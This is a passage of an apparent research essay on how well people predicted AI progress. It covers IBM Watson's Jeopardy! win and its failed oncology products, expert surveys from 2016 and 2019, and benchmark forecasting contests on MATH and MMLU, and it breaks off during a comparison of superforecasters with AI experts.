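DeepQA combined more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding possible answers and weighing evidence. Ferrucci and colleagues explained it using clues such as "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974."

Watson first analysed the clue by looking for the word that showed what type of answer to find. This could be a word like "city" or "composer", but here it was only "he". The team counted 2,500 types in a sample of 20,000 clues, and the 200 most common covered less than half of them, so the team could not prepare a list of answers for each type. Watson also split some clues into parts. To find the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, it had to identify all four before it could compare their positions and choose North Korea.

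Watson then searched for possible answers in a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literature, with no internet connection during play. It ran several kinds of search at once and took article titles and names from the passages it found, which produced several hundred candidates. The candidates for the pardon clue included Nixon and Ford. The team tuned this stage so that the correct answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues. Later stages could not recover a missing answer, so accuracy could not go much above that figure.

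A quick check then reduced the candidates to about 100. Watson searched again for each one, adding the candidate's name to the words of the clue. One passage it found for Nixon was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

More than 50 scoring programs then compared the candidates with such passages. One counted the words shared by the clue and the passage, and gave Nixon and Ford almost the same score because both names appear in the passage. Another compared the grammar and found that Nixon was the one pardoned, as the clue required. Other programs checked places and dates. For a clue about a man who took a job as a tax collector in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and the dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

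Finally, Watson merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined each answer's scores into one estimate of how likely it was to be right. A machine-learning program determined how much weight to give each score, using old clues with known answers. Errors often showed that a score had too much influence or that a useful one was missing. An early version responded "kosher" to a clue about what grasshoppers mainly eat because of a program that matched short strings of words. According to Welty in *Engineering Challenges in Building Watson*, the team fixed this by adding a comparison of sentence structure.

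Watson then used its estimate for the best answer to decide whether to press the buzzer. Since a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, a player who ignores the opponents should respond whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent. Watson adjusted this threshold for the state of the game. Ferrucci told the US television series NOVA, in *Watson on Jeopardy!*, that the machine needed more confidence when it was far ahead and accepted more risk when it was far behind. Watson used separate models of the game to set its bets.

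All this took about two hours per clue on a single processor core. But the work could be split into many independent pieces, so the team divided it among 2,880 cores. Dividing it perfectly would cut two hours (7,200 seconds) to 2.5 seconds. Welty reported about two seconds, and IBM's slides give a range of two to six.

### Odds and polls before the broadcast

Most recorded predictions of the match date from the last few weeks before it, after IBM had named the contestants. Watson's opponents were Jennings and Brad Rutter. Rutter had won over $3.2 million on the show, more than anyone else. On January 17, the bookmaker Bodog (2011) published odds of 5/6 on Watson and 5/2 on each man.

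At odds of 5/2, a winning £2 bet pays £5 plus the original £2. A bettor breaks even by winning two such bets in seven, so the odds imply a probability of 2/(5 + 2), or 28.6 percent. Odds of 5/6 imply 6/(5 + 6), or 54.5 percent.

The three probabilities add up to 111.7 percent, although only one contestant could win. The extra 11.7 points are the bookmaker's margin. A bettor would have had to stake £54.55 on Watson and £28.57 on each man, a total of £111.69, to be sure of getting £100 back, and the bookmaker would have kept the other £11.69.

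Dividing each figure by 1.117 to remove Bodog's margin gives Watson an estimated 48.8 percent chance of winning and each man 25.6 percent. Bodog called Watson the odds-on favourite, and it was likelier to win than either opponent, but the two men together had a 51.2 percent chance, so the odds slightly favoured a human victory. This calculation assumes that Bodog spread its margin evenly. If it had cut the odds on the men more than those on Watson, Bodog's own estimate of Watson's chance would have been a little above half.

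The Brier score for a 48.8 percent forecast of an event that happened is (0.488 − 1)², or 0.26. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent would have scored 0.25. One match is not enough to judge a bookmaker, but these odds contained almost no information about whether the machine would win.

The odds also came three days after the match ended. The public did not know the result, so most bettors were still predicting it. But IBM executives and major clients had been in the audience, and any of them could have bet on a result they had seen.

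Readers of a data-mining website were more confident in Watson. In the poll on KDnuggets' *IBM Watson vs Humans in Jeopardy* (2011), 94 of 156 votes (60 percent) went to Watson, 50 (32 percent) to Jennings or Rutter, and 12 (8 percent) to "not sure". Among those who chose a side, 65 percent chose Watson. These are shares of voters, not probabilities, since all 94 might have thought Watson only slightly more likely to win. The site's editor added that if IBM lost this time it would win soon, because computers were improving and people were not. He also mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of full-fledged AI in less than 50 years, which concerns a different event and is still unresolved.

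For Scientific American's *Oh, the humanity*, a reporter asked 26 staff members on the first day of the broadcast who would win. Half chose a human, and more than half of those named Jennings, while nobody named Rutter. One thought people's accuracy in making associations would beat Watson's processing power and guesswork. Most of those who favoured Watson were impressed by a short demonstration a month earlier, in which the machine finished with $4,400 and Jennings came second with $3,400. None of the three players gave a wrong answer in the demonstration, so speed decided the result.

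The staff also guessed the margin. Their answers ran from several hundred dollars to $20,000, for one side or the other.

Some experts who were asked about Watson before the match gave reasonable views of the science but avoided predicting the result, so their answers can't be scored as forecasts. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, told NOVA that it didn't matter to him whether Watson won, because the advance was that it could compete at all. Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, also thought that being competitive was probably the bigger achievement.

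### The result and the argument over the buzzer

Watson won easily. A reader of Aaronson's blog recalled the final totals as about $77,000 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,000 for Rutter. On those figures, Watson's margin over Jennings was about $53,000, more than two and a half times the largest margin guessed at Scientific American.

The practice games had been closer. Watson had won 64 percent of its games against former contestants by the time Ferrucci and colleagues published their account in the autumn of 2010. The team thought Watson still had to become more accurate and faster to compete with the very best players. A bookmaker who started from that 64 percent and allowed for stronger opponents could well have put Watson's chances close to even.

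The size of the win led to a dispute over how much of it Watson owed to the buzzer. Aaronson argued on February 17, 2011, that the show had mostly demonstrated that computers react faster than people. He thought Watson would still have done "amazingly well" if the contestants had taken turns, but that the match would have been much closer. He suggested delaying Watson's buzzer by a tenth of a second.

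IBM had already given up one advantage, since its spokesman had expected in 2009 that Watson would connect electronically to the buzzer system, but in the match it had to press a mechanical button. Ferrucci answered the remaining complaint, according to another reader's report of a webcast, by saying that people had their own advantage. They could hear the host and anticipate the end of the clue, so in theory they could press almost as soon as the buzzers became active. Watson could not hear and could only react to the signal.

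Another reader called this misleading. People can beat a machine's reaction time by anticipating, but they risk the half-second penalty for pressing early, and in practice this favoured Watson. Others had seen Jennings and Rutter look annoyed when they could not buzz in, although they sometimes beat Watson on clues where its confidence was high. Aaronson responded to the objection that the match had simply followed the show's rules. He said that IBM had already obtained changes to suit a machine, such as receiving the clues as electronic text, and that a change to give the humans a fair chance at the buzzer would have been just as reasonable.

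The accuracy figures mostly support Aaronson. In IBM's 2010 tests, Watson was right on about 85 percent of the clues it attempted, at the lower end of the range for human winners and below Jennings's 92 percent. Better accuracy therefore probably doesn't explain why Watson's total was three times Jennings's.

A simplified calculation shows how much speed can matter. Suppose three players can each answer 70 percent of the clues, independently of one another. If they are equally fast, each gets to answer about 32 percent of the clues. If one is always fastest on the buzzer, that player answers 70 percent and the other two answer about 14 percent each. Real players tend to know the same easy clues, which makes the advantage of speed even larger.

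But speed would have been useless without the improvement in accuracy. A machine that always buzzed first and answered like PIQUANT would have got only 13 of every 100 clues right and quickly lost money. The buzzer probably explains most of the margin. We can't tell from one match whether Watson would have won without its buzzer advantage, because speed, knowledge and luck with the bets could all have affected the result.

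How much this matters for forecasts depends on the resolution criterion. A forecast that a computer would win at *Jeopardy!* came true, since fast reactions are part of the game and had helped Jennings too. The open-advancement report by Ferrucci and colleagues had included speed in its definition of the problem two years earlier. The match did not settle a forecast that a computer would know more answers than the best human players.

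### Who was wrong, and what the team knew

No known published forecast put the win later than 2011. The doubters inside IBM may have been badly wrong, but their views are known only from an undated recollection. The only dates experts published, in the roadmap by Burger and colleagues, were too early. Watson is therefore weak evidence that experts underestimated computers' ability to answer questions.

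The clearest mistakes came from the people who picked Jennings or Rutter to win in 2011, including half of the Scientific American staff and about a third of the voters on KDnuggets. They misjudged the result of a match that had already been played, a much smaller error than being wrong by ten or twenty years about when a technology will arrive.

Until 2010, Ferrucci's team had far better information than anyone outside it. Outsiders could see the TREC scores, which suggested that the field was improving slowly and did badly on unfamiliar questions. The team had measured the gap between its software and human winners, and could watch it shrink. It tested the whole system every two weeks on clues it had not used for development, and ran more than 8,000 recorded experiments in four years. Before trying an idea, it estimated how many more clues the software could get right as a result. By the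 end of 2008 it also knew that more hardware could solve its most visible problem, the two hours its software took per clue.

Much of this information became public in the autumn of 2010, when the team published its article with the chart, the accuracy figures and the 64 percent record in practice games. Anyone betting in January 2011 could have read it. The progress since then, including the November 2010 version, and the outcome of the match remained private.

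The team's advantage also applied only to this game. They had no comparable record of tests for the uses IBM planned next, such as helping doctors in hospitals.

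## What IBM predicted for Watson in medicine after the win

Ferrucci's group at IBM estimated that it could win the quiz in three to five years, and it won in about four. After the win, IBM and its partners published forecasts about Watson in medicine. Researchers had made the quiz estimate when deciding whether to start a project, but most of the medical forecasts came from executives and hospitals with a product to promote.

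### When Watson would reach doctors

On February 17, 2011, the day after the last episode of the match, IBM and Nuance, a speech-recognition company, announced that they would adapt Watson to help diagnose and treat patients (IBM, 2011). They expected the first commercial products in 18 to 24 months, or between August 2012 and February 2013.

IBM then looked for medical partners. It announced an agreement with the health insurer WellPoint in September 2011, according to eWeek's *IBM Watson to Aid Sloan-Kettering With Cancer Research*, and one with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, in March 2012. Memorial Sloan Kettering said the plan was to try the system with a few oncologists in late 2012 and distribute it more widely in late 2013.

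The first commercial products appeared in early 2013. If a launch is enough to count the 2011 forecast as met, it was about right, although the products came from the work with WellPoint and Sloan Kettering. Memorial Sloan Kettering's announcement, *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, listed a cancer adviser that covered only lung cancer at first and two tools that helped WellPoint review doctors' treatment requests. WellPoint expected more than 1,600 providers to be using one of the review tools by the end of the year, but the first two medical groups to adopt the cancer adviser had not yet tested it. In January 2014, theCUBE Research reported that Sloan Kettering's doctors hoped to start using their application later that year, so the forecast of wide distribution in late 2013 was too early.

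Manoj Saxena, who ran IBM's Watson business, made the most cautious forecast. In about 2011 he predicted that commercial acceptance could take ten years (IT Jungle, 2014).

### What Watson would earn

A leaked transcript made IBM's revenue forecasts for Watson public. ITPro's *IBM creates $1bn Watson business group* reported that the head of the Watson division expected $1 billion a year by 2018. In October 2013 IBM's chief executive, Virginia Rometty, told executives the goal was $10 billion a year within ten years, according to IT Business Edge's *Is IBM Watson Struggling?* (2014). SiliconANGLE's *IBM struggling to monetize Watson* (2014) gave 2018 as the deadline for the $10 billion, but the other reports agree on ten years.

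Watson had earned less than $100 million in total by then. Starting from $100 million a year, revenue would have to grow about 58 percent a year to reach the first target of $1 billion in five years, and the same rate would bring it to the second target of $10 billion five years later. Watson's yearly revenue was below $100 million, so it would have had to grow even faster.

Outsiders can't check the 2018 figure. When reporters asked about Watson in 2017, IBM said only that it was "already an important part" of a $20 billion analytics business. IBM almost certainly missed the ten-year target. In July 2021, The New York Times' *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* reported that Watson had not remade any industry or lifted IBM's fortunes, and that IBM's share price had fallen by more than 10 percent since the quiz.

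### The project at MD Anderson

On October 18, 2013, MD Anderson (2013), a cancer hospital in Houston, announced that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer". The hospital's Oncology Expert Advisor would read patients' records, suggest treatments and match patients with clinical trials, starting with leukaemia. At the launch, a doctor showed how Watson used 25,000 leukaemia cases to recommend treatments for individual patients. Saxena told reporters that Watson "learns and grows like humans do" (The Texas Tribune, 2013). On November 12, the hospital wrote in *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013) that its doctors and researchers would "soon" use the system.

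MD Anderson halted its Watson project in late 2016. A University of Texas audit put the cost at $62.1 million and found that the hospital had skirted the university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). The project had switched from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and planned trials at two other hospitals never took place, according to a Forbes report that Best Practice AI quotes. The hospital also changed its medical records software during the project, as ITPro Today's *Dr. Watson gets benched at University of Texas' MD Anderson* noted.

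According to MM+M, IBM replied that the tool had agreed with experts 90 percent of the time and could have been deployed. The audit does not settle that claim because it examined how the hospital bought services, not whether the tool's advice was good. Much of the $62.1 million went to outside consultants rather than IBM.

### What agreement with doctors measures

IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with Sloan Kettering. The fullest account is a 2017 investigation by STAT, a medical news site, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. More than 50 hospitals had agreements to use the system, but only two in the United States had adopted it. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. The system marked its preferred treatments for each patient in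 green, alternatives in orange and treatments it advised against in red.

Most research on the product measured concordance, the share of patients for whom Watson and local doctors chose the same treatment. Concordance was about 33 percent in an unpublished Danish study and as high as 96 percent for some cancers elsewhere. When STAT investigated, these results had appeared only as conference abstracts, and nearly all the studies involved a paying customer or IBM staff.

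In a full paper from Manipal Hospitals in India, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) later reported 93 percent agreement between Watson and doctors on 638 breast cancers. A case counted as agreement if the doctors' choice was among either Watson's preferred treatments or its alternatives, which is easier than matching a first choice. The doctors also reviewed the cases where they had disagreed with Watson, to allow for treatments that had become available since their original decisions. They did not know which advice was Watson's, but reviewing only the disagreements could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

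Even a fair agreement rate of 90 percent would not show much about whether patients benefit. For 90 patients in every 100, Watson would recommend what the doctors had already chosen. It could improve or worsen treatment only for the other ten, and the agreement rate does not measure whether Watson or the doctors were right about them.

The rate also depends on which doctors take part. Sloan Kettering's specialists trained Watson to recommend treatments, so it agreed more often with doctors who followed similar guidelines. The low rate in Denmark may reflect different medical practice as much as bad advice. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost every time, which shows how much they relied on it but not whether the suggestions were correct.

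More direct evidence of bad advice came in July 2018, when Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, described internal documents obtained by STAT that recorded "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The same year, the Wall Street Journal found that more than a dozen IBM partners and clients had stopped or reduced their Watson cancer projects, according to an extract on pbokelly's blog, *IBM Has a Watson Dilemma* (2018).

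### Why the quiz result did not carry over

A patient's record can run to hundreds of pages, whereas a quiz clue is a sentence or two long and contains everything the player needs. Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, told STAT that her team spent countless hours dealing with the abbreviations, mistakes and varied writing styles in patient records. She said nobody had expected teaching a machine to read them to be so hard. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reported in 2015 that hospitals had designed electronic records mainly for administration, not for care.

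A clue also has one short answer that somebody has already written down. Watson collected hundreds of candidate answers and scored them. In Aventine's *And the winner is…Watson!*, Ferrucci compared this to turning an open question into a multiple-choice one. The method works only if the right answer is among the candidates. A literature search could not have settled one question that came up in a training session STAT attended. Three Sloan Kettering doctors had to tell Watson what to recommend when bladder cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon doubted that removing the bladder would help, and the radiation specialist pointed out that not every decision has a trial to support it.

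The doctors therefore supplied the recommendations themselves, and Watson searched separately for studies to support them. This may explain a complaint from Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon. Kang said Watson sometimes recommended a drug for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes but cited a study of patients whose cancer had spread there, and could not explain the choice.

The quiz team could immediately check Watson's answers against decades of old games. Ferrucci recalled that when a colleague sorted the results by date, accuracy was 10 percent lower on clues from after the mid-1980s. That drop was enough to keep Watson from competing with champions, but the team found the problem before the match and could work on it.

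Cancer treatments can't be checked so quickly. It may take years to learn whether a patient survives, and nobody can see how the same patient would have done on another drug. Researchers have to compare groups of similar patients, and those groups soon become small. Chin considered even 10,000 lung-cancer patients too few. If ten yes-or-no characteristics matter, such as whether the tumour has a certain mutation, they divide the patients into 1,024 groups, which average fewer than ten patients each and must be split further to compare treatments.

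Sloan Kettering's doctors trained Watson for Oncology to reproduce their own treatment preferences, not to learn from patient survival. The team could therefore measure how well it imitated the doctors, but not whether it chose better treatments. They had no equivalent of the chart that had guided the quiz project.

The right treatment also varies with time and place. A presentation at one conference changed the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week. Mark Kris, Sloan Kettering's lead Watson trainer, admitted that updating the system had been "a struggle". In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

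### The defence of Watson

Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, rejected the argument that the company should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson. He told STAT that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes for paratroopers because their value is obvious, and he thought the same was true of bringing the best information to a medical decision. But a trained oncologist would usually have chosen the same treatment without Watson, so its benefit was much smaller than that of preventing a fatal fall and needed to be measured.

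Norden's argument is stronger where specialists are scarce. The Mongolian patients would otherwise have seen general doctors with little or no cancer training. S. P. Somashekhar, who led the Indian study, said that for every case his hospital's board of 20 doctors discussed, five more were not discussed. Watson could produce advice on those cases in seconds.

Other users valued the system for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of its recommendations. A doctor in Taiwan said it spared his colleagues from searching the literature for survival rates. Uhn Lee, who ran the Watson programme at a South Korean hospital, found that junior doctors could use the figures on its screen to challenge their seniors. These accounts are believable, but they come from hospitals that had chosen to use Watson, and IBM had no completed study of its effect on patients.

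### The sale, and the language models that followed

IBM formed a health division, Watson Health, in 2015 and spent about $4 billion on companies with medical data, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*. By July 2021 it had discontinued Watson for Oncology, its cancer adviser, according to Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* (2021). In January 2022 it agreed to sell the division's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. The companies did not disclose the price, which Bloomberg put at more than $1 billion. The sale is better evidence of how IBM's acquisitions fared than of how Watson for Oncology did, because IBM had already discontinued that product.

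Language models later did much better on medical questions, and by 2025 the leading ones had near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams. But an exam question, like a quiz clue, supplies the relevant facts and has an agreed answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when ordinary people have to supply the facts. They gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use a language model or any other source they liked. The models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the comparison group.

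Results from real clinics were more encouraging. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a language model that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors judged that these clinicians made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. But patients' reports of recovery did not clearly differ between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so as of late 2026 neither result shows what the newest systems can do.

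IBM was right that computers would become able to answer difficult medical questions, but its dates were about a decade too early. Its forecast for Watson itself was entirely wrong. The language models that now answer such questions work differently from Watson, and other companies built the leading ones. Saxena's forecast of ten years was IBM's best, but 2021 was still too early for medicine, and IBM had given up on its cancer adviser by then. The larger promise, that a computer's advice would help cancer patients live longer, is still unproven. The Nairobi study counted clinicians' errors in primary care, not cancer survival.

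## Forecasts of AI on factual questions and exams since 2016

IBM's medical forecasts were about its own product, but since 2016 several groups have collected forecasts about AI systems in general. Some groups ask AI researchers what year a task will become possible. Others ask forecasters what the best score on a particular benchmark will be by a set date.

### The dates researchers gave in 2016

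In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 replied. Respondents had spent less time in the field than a sample of non-respondents (an average of 8.6 years, compared with 11.1) but came from a similar mix of regions.

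The survey covered 32 milestones, and each respondent saw only a few. Respondents estimated when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of this. Others gave the chance that the task would be feasible within a set number of years. The two ways of asking should produce the same forecast but did not, so Grace and colleagues averaged the results.

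The table gives Grace and colleagues' results for tasks that involve knowledge or exams. They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 percent. These dates are therefore not medians in the sense used so far.

| Task | Researchers asked | Years until an even chance | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 46 | 7.2 | 2023 |
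| Write a simple sorting program from a specification and examples | 36 | 8.2 | 2024 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 42 | 9.6 | 2026 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 38 | 9.8 | 2026 |
| Give good answers to factual questions that have no definite answer | 47 | 10.0 | 2026 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 45 | 33.8 | 2050 |

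One of the easily searched questions was which poison oleander plants contain. An open-ended one was when home insurance covers a new roof.

The 2023 date for easily searched questions looks very accurate on a lenient reading. Language models that could search the web reached the public early that year, and they answered most such questions well. But the milestone required the machine to answer "any" such question better than an expert who could also look things up, and language models still sometimes produce false statements that sound confident. On a strict reading of "any", the milestone arguably remains unmet in 2026, which would make the forecast at least three years too early.

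The essay forecast was too late on almost any reading. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write passable school essays, and the models of 2023 could write good ones, about three years before the forecast date. The error is closer to four years if we count from when a leading laboratory could have built such a system. The survey also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 meant software that looks for copied text. A newly written essay passes such software easily. Teachers now also use software that tries to recognise machine writing, and requiring essays to pass that too would give a later date.

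Language models could write short sorting programs by about 2021, three years before the forecast date. But this may not meet the survey's terms, which allowed the machine only a specification and some examples. Public code contains many copies of the standard sorting methods, so a model trained on it may be reproducing a program, whereas the researchers had imagined the machine working one out.

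The largest miss is probably the forecast that AI had an even chance of succeeding by 2050 at the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with similarly difficult problems. The two contests differ, but the forecast now looks about 25 years too late.

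The same respondents were too optimistic about some other tasks. They gave even odds to a machine beating the best human players on new levels of the video game Angry Birds by mid-2019, and to a robot folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by early 2022. Robots in early 2022 were far slower than that. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Angry Birds milestone was still unmet in June 2022, but suggests that it might be feasible, because academic teams with little computing power had won the yearly Angry Birds contest most years and no large company had tried. The forecast was about what a laboratory could do if it chose to, so it is hard to prove wrong unless a laboratory makes the attempt.

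### The 2019 survey, and two ways of pooling answers

Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey in late 2019, contacting 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences and using forecasts from 296 of them. Their milestones left out the factual questions and replaced the school essay with a ten-page essay for a college history class. They asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", which is easier to check than when it would be feasible.

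The forecast dates moved earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys. The new wording should have pushed them later, because a task has to be feasible before anyone can achieve it. The date for the Putnam contest moved 29.3 years earlier and the date for a machine-written bestseller 24.7 years earlier. Researchers had evidently noticed the progress in language models, although statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the overall shift was larger than chance would produce.

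To compare the surveys, Zhang and colleagues pooled both sets of answers with a new formula. They described each person's curve by two numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale, and took the median of each number across the group. This moved the 2016 survey's date for the bestseller from 2049 to 2059, and its date for outperforming professional game testers on every Atari game from 2025 to late 2033. A program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, met the Atari milestone in March 2020. The 2016 forecast was therefore either five or more than thirteen years too late, depending on a statistical choice made after the researchers had answered.

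Forecasts can also be checked without relying on single dates, by adding up the probabilities given to several milestones. If ten milestones each have a 30 percent chance of happening by a deadline, a forecaster should expect about three of them to happen. Zhang and colleagues added up the 2016 probabilities and found that respondents had expected 3.92 milestones to be reached by January 1, 2022. Two were reached, one for the Atari games and one for a poker program that beat top professionals. The 2019 respondents had expected 1.65, and one was reached. Both differences could be due to chance, and if anything they suggest slight overconfidence.

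That count probably missed some successes. Zhang and colleagues thought that by June 2022 systems might already be able to write the school essay and answer the factual questions, but they knew of nobody who had tested the latest language models on those exact tasks. ChatGPT came out five months later. Someone scoring the forecasts in January 2022 would have found no sign that researchers had predicted these advances too late, but several such signs had appeared by January 2024.

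### Steinhardt's contest

The second method avoids most of these arguments over wording. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a forecasting platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Two of the four benchmarks resemble exams. MATH, which Steinhardt's own group had published, consists of problems from mathematics contests, with no answer options to choose from. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from exams ranging from high school to professional qualification. The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 requires systems to recognise actions in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 requires them to classify small pictures altered slightly to fool them.

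Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the ranges that forecasters had thought 90 percent likely to contain them. Progress on the altered pictures was slower than predicted. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that systems' capabilities were improving faster than their robustness.

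The forecast of about 12 percent on MATH came from Hypermind's forecasters, most of whom had no special knowledge of AI, but people often retell it as a failure by AI researchers. Marginal Revolution's *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024), for example, attributed it to "researchers". Steinhardt thought that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. His evidence came from conversations, and no researchers had registered forecasts that he could score. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what any model could do. Steinhardt was also astonished that the forecasters expected a score above 50 percent by 2025. He wrote in 2021 that their trend would lead to 80 percent by about 2028, which "still just seems wild to me". According to Marginal Revolution, the record stood at 90 percent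 by June 2024.

The contest's design may have made the forecasters look worse than they were. Each benchmark had a prize fund of $5,000, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that a wider range might have included the MMLU result, but that the MATH result would very probably still have been above it.

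Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety's software had no such limit. The group gave about a 75 percent chance that the score would be below 50.3 percent, a level that a system reached in 2022.

### The MATH error in points and in months

The forecasters missed the June 2022 score on MATH by 37.6 percentage points. To turn this into time, we can use the rest of their forecast, which was 21 percent for June 2023, 31 percent for June 2024 and 52 percent for June 2025. If scores had risen steadily between those dates, they would have reached 50.3 percent about eleven months after June 2024:

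(50.3 − 31) / (52 − 31) = 0.92 years, or 11 months

The forecast corresponds to the end of May 2025. A system reached the score on June 30, 2022, so by this measure progress was about 35 months ahead.

However, the result came out on the last day that counted, when a Google model called Minerva raised the record on MATH from about 7 percent to 50.3 percent. If Google had published a day later, the result for June 2022 would have been about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been nearly six points too high. The forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic, even though their beliefs and AI's abilities would have been the same.

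In 2021, forecasters predicted a best score of 21 percent for June 2023 and 52 percent for June 2025. The best score in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, 48.6 points above the forecast. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, closed on January 1, 2025, with a best score of 94.8 percent, already almost 43 points above the forecast for June 2025.

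Measuring forecast errors in percentage points also introduces a bias, because a record score can rise but not fall. In 2021 the record was 6.9 percent, so a forecast of 12.7 percent could be too high by at most 5.8 points but too low by as much as 87.3. One surprise can therefore dominate the average, as it can with errors in years, but with points the bias makes forecasters look too pessimistic.

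The choice of benchmarks also contributes to underestimates of progress. Researchers design new benchmarks around questions that current systems get wrong, so scores start low and have room to rise. By the time researchers built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects, the leading models were scoring above 90 percent on MMLU. When the best score on a test is already that high, forecasters can underestimate further progress by no more than ten points.

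### Better forecasts after the surprise

In July 2022, after criticising everyone's forecasts, Steinhardt published his own for June 2023, which he scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result of 69.6 percent was at his 41st percentile, meaning that he had given a 41 percent chance to a lower score. The MMLU result of 86.4 percent was at his 66th percentile. He had therefore expected slightly faster progress than occurred on MATH and slightly slower progress on MMLU, both ordinary errors. The combined forecast of Metaculus users was slightly better than his.

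The Hypermind forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt and could read what he had written. They did well on MATH, but their range for MMLU again did not include the result. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5 percent when Steinhardt published his own, and he said it was too low because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2 percent.

Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether it had been right as well as his forecast. He had listed several ways MATH scores might improve and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was about 19. He later estimated that GPT-4, a larger and better trained model, accounted for more than half of it. He thought most of the rest came from training the model on its own worked solutions. He had expected these kinds of improvement but had forgotten that new models would also learn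 from more data.

Some people had information that outside forecasters could not get. A Hypermind participant later wrote that they had declined to answer the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. IBM's team also knew more than outsiders before Watson's match. A forecast of the best published score a year ahead is partly a forecast of results that companies already have but have not announced.

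People can disagree about what counts even when a forecast is about a benchmark. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3 percent on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Many contest problems become much easier if a program can try a thousand possible answers. Commenters on Steinhardt's article disagreed about whether running code was allowed. One pointed to a rule against calculators, which someone had added in a comment on the Metaculus question in early 2022. Another saw no such rule in the question itself and thought that a system's tools were part of the system. The difference between 69.6 and 84.3 percent is almost as large as the previous year's gain.

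### Superforecasters and AI experts

A larger project in the same period compared AI researchers with professional forecasters, which Steinhardt's contest could not do. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, chosen for their measured record of accurate forecasts and usually without special knowledge of the subject. The others were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, climate or pandemics. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in groups and could then revise them.

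By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* singled out four on AI, including one about QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
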